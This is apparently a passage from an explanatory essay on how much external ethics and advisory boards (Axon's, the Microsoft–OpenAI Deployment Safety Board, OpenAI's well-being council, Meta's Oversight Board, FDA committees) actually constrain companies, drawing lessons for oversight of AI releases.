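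Axon had sold no Taser drones by September 2023. In 2026 its president, Josh Isner, said the company was still exploring their use by police tactical teams and eventually in responding to mass shootings, according to Barchart's *Axon Enterprise Sees AI Counter Drone Demand Fueling Next Growth Wave*.

Meanwhile, Campus Guardian Angel, a start-up in Texas, went ahead with drones in schools. Its drones distract an attacker with noise, fire pepper balls and ram the person at high speed. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reported in May that eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned to try them with state funding. One high school was to have 39. The drones had never been used against an actual school shooter, and safety experts called them impractical. They carry no Tasers, and Axon's board had no authority over another firm, so even if Axon had fully obeyed its board, it could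 have kept only its own drones out of schools.

Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. An Axon executive vice president leads the council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website. At a police conference in October 2026, Smith said that the council's recommendations had not always been easy to hear, but that Axon preferred to hear the council's concerns early (Police1, *Axon CEO Rick Smith urges police leaders to help shape the future*, 2026). Without published advice, outsiders cannot compare what the council recommended with what Axon did.

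The board's success on face recognition lasted six years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on watch lists. The cameras did not alert the around 50 officers wearing them to matches during their shifts, because trained staff reviewed the results later. Smith called the trial early-stage field research and argued that the technology had become significantly more accurate. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

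New evidence is a good reason to revisit old advice, and the 2019 board had objected to the technology as it was then. Friedman objected to the process. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and he wanted local legislators to debate the technology before police used it. The Edmonton police commission had reviewed the trial without objecting, but Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day they announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported in April 2026 that people were still arguing about whether the trial had been legal.

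### Committees at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta

A few well-known cases can show different ways a committee loses its influence, but not how often such boards succeed. Reporters cover a board when its members resign in protest, and seldom hear about a product that a company quietly changed after a difficult meeting.

Google announced an external advisory council in March 2019 and shut it down about a week later. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. The council never met, so the episode doesn't show whether Google would have taken its advice.

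Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through its search engine Bing, without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some of it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. OpenAI's directors had not known about the test either. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), an independent director learned of it from an employee in a hallway.

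This board had more formal power than Axon's because a release required its approval, not just its advice. But Microsoft could run the model on its own servers, and the board could not block a test it did not know about. A committee with a veto therefore needs a technical or contractual barrier to launching without its approval, or at least a reliable way of finding out about launches.

OpenAI formed an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Its eight members were researchers and clinicians who study how technology affects mental health, and the company said it remained responsible for its own decisions. On the day OpenAI introduced the council, CEO Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI had consulted several members informally before then, but the council had no chance to discuss the plan as a body before he announced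 it.

The feature did not appear in December. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the council's members had unanimously objected to it at a meeting in January, and that OpenAI had told them it would go ahead. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The advisers got the outcome they wanted, though their advice may have mattered mostly because it reached the newspapers. Staff and investors had also raised concerns, and the company was cutting back on side projects at the time.

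Meta's Oversight Board has the strongest powers of these bodies, within a narrow field. If it rules that Facebook or Instagram should restore a post, Meta must comply unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta may reject those recommendations but must respond publicly within 60 days. Meta does not need the board's permission to launch a product or change a policy. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not said publicly whether it had first examined their effect on human rights.

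Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, which probably helps explain why it agreed to binding decisions on posts. A binding decision on an AI release could cost a developer billions of dollars, so Meta's compliance is weak evidence that a developer would accept the same arrangement for a new model.

### How often the US drug regulator follows its committees

Drug regulation provides many more cases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts whether a new drug is safe and effective. After hearing from the manufacturer, the FDA's own reviewers and the public, the committee usually votes, but the FDA may overrule it.

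*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval et al., 2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes that could be compared with them. The agency approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed.

An earlier study seems to show the opposite tendency. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time after meetings from 2008 to 2015. In three quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee. The two studies covered different years and different mixes of decisions. Their results may also differ because Daval and colleagues followed each drug until late 2022. If the FDA rejected a drug in 2012, as its committee had advised,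 and approved it in 2015 after another trial, they would count an approval after a negative vote. So in some of the cases behind the one-third figure, the agency may have taken its advisers' advice and waited for better evidence, rather than ignoring them.

High agreement also doesn't prove that the committees had much influence. The FDA's staff and its advisers read the same trial results, so they would often reach the same conclusion independently. A committee makes a visible difference only when the agency was leaning the other way, and outsiders rarely know whether it was.

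Until 2007, members of FDA committees generally announced their votes one after another, so a member near the end could go along with the earlier ones. Economists call this herding, and Newham and Midjord found signs of it in sequential FDA votes in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019). Since 2007, members have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing a button, and then each has explained their vote aloud. Members can no longer copy votes, but they still spend the day listening to one another, so an influential speaker can sway the others before the vote. Under either system, a decision-maker should not treat a ten-to-one vote as eleven independent judgements.

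The best-known recent departure concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed unlikely to work. Later analysis suggested a benefit at the high dose in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the committee considered whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug was effective. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

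The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 because the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had not voted on that argument, and an FDA official had told it at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid in this way. Three members resigned, but the approval stood. Biogen gained less from the approval than it might have because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted payment mostly to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

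Like Axon, the FDA asked its advisers one question, received an unwelcome answer, and went ahead on grounds they had not considered. This can happen honestly, since new arguments do come up after a vote. But a decision-maker who can always change the question can overrule its advisers without admitting it. A release body could guard against this by requiring the developer to bring any new justification back to the committee before acting on it.

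The FDA now consults these committees less often, which can reduce their influence even if nobody overrules them. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the agency's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from meetings on individual drugs. That year the FDA also held public expert panels outside the formal committee system, on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy.

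### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The FDA's advisers usually examine randomised trials, in which some patients get the drug and others do not. The manufacturer has to specify beforehand what would count as success. No such trial can establish whether a model's safeguards will hold against attackers who adapt to them. A developer can also change a hosted model every week, whereas a drug stays the same after approval.

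The law requires substantial evidence that a drug is effective before the FDA can approve it, so a committee can argue about whether the evidence meets a standard that Congress set. An AI developer in the United States mostly applies its own standard, which it can rewrite.

FDA committees advise a public regulator that can refuse permission to sell a drug and earns nothing from its sales, whereas Axon's board advised the company selling the product. Even if the FDA followed its committees' advice in 88% of cases, that would be very weak evidence of how often a developer would follow advice to give up its own revenue. The figure is more relevant to proposals for an AI regulator with expert advisers, such as the scientific panel that advises the European Commission.

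### Why some advice had more effect

The advice that companies followed generally required them to give up little or came alongside other pressure. Axon gave up face recognition while the public was turning against it, and OpenAI shelved its erotica feature when staff and investors were also uneasy. The drone, by contrast, was an idea Smith had described in a 2019 book, and Friedman thought it was one of Smith's dreams. The board warned Axon before the company made any public commitment, but the warning was of limited use if Smith, the chief executive, had made up his mind years before.

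Confidentiality also weakened Axon's board, because its members had signed agreements not to disclose unreleased products. They could publish their report on the drone only because Axon had made the idea public, and by then the company had already presented its case. When Axon disclosed the vote in June 2022, readers learned that a majority had objected, but the reasons came out seven months later. If the board had been allowed to publish its reasons at the same time as any announcement, customers and reporters could have asked Axon about the 18,000 police forces on the first day.

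Companies also find it easier to ignore advice they don't have to answer. Axon had promised to consult its board, but the members could only complain or leave if it broke that promise. Meta has to reply publicly to its board's policy recommendations. A 2007 US law requires the FDA to send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee before approving it, or to explain why it didn't. Neither requirement forces Meta or the FDA to follow the advice. But if a developer had to publish its answer to each of a committee's objections before a launch, it would find it harder to act within days of a tragedy, or to replace the question the committee had considered with a different one.

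At Axon, resignations worked within hours after the vote had failed. The company had gained credibility from the respected critics on its board, and lost it all at once when nine of them left. The three members who resigned over aducanumab had no such effect, because the FDA's authority to approve drugs comes from the law rather than its advisers' reputations. A large AI developer with hundreds of millions of customers might also withstand a few resignations, particularly if the advisers were little known.

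After the nine left Axon's ethics board, however, they could no longer object to the Edmonton trial as members, and the company could choose their successors and write new rules. Ryan Calo, one of the nine, concluded that ethics boards need legal backing, telling The Markup that "law is the place where society goes to decide what's forbidden and what's required."
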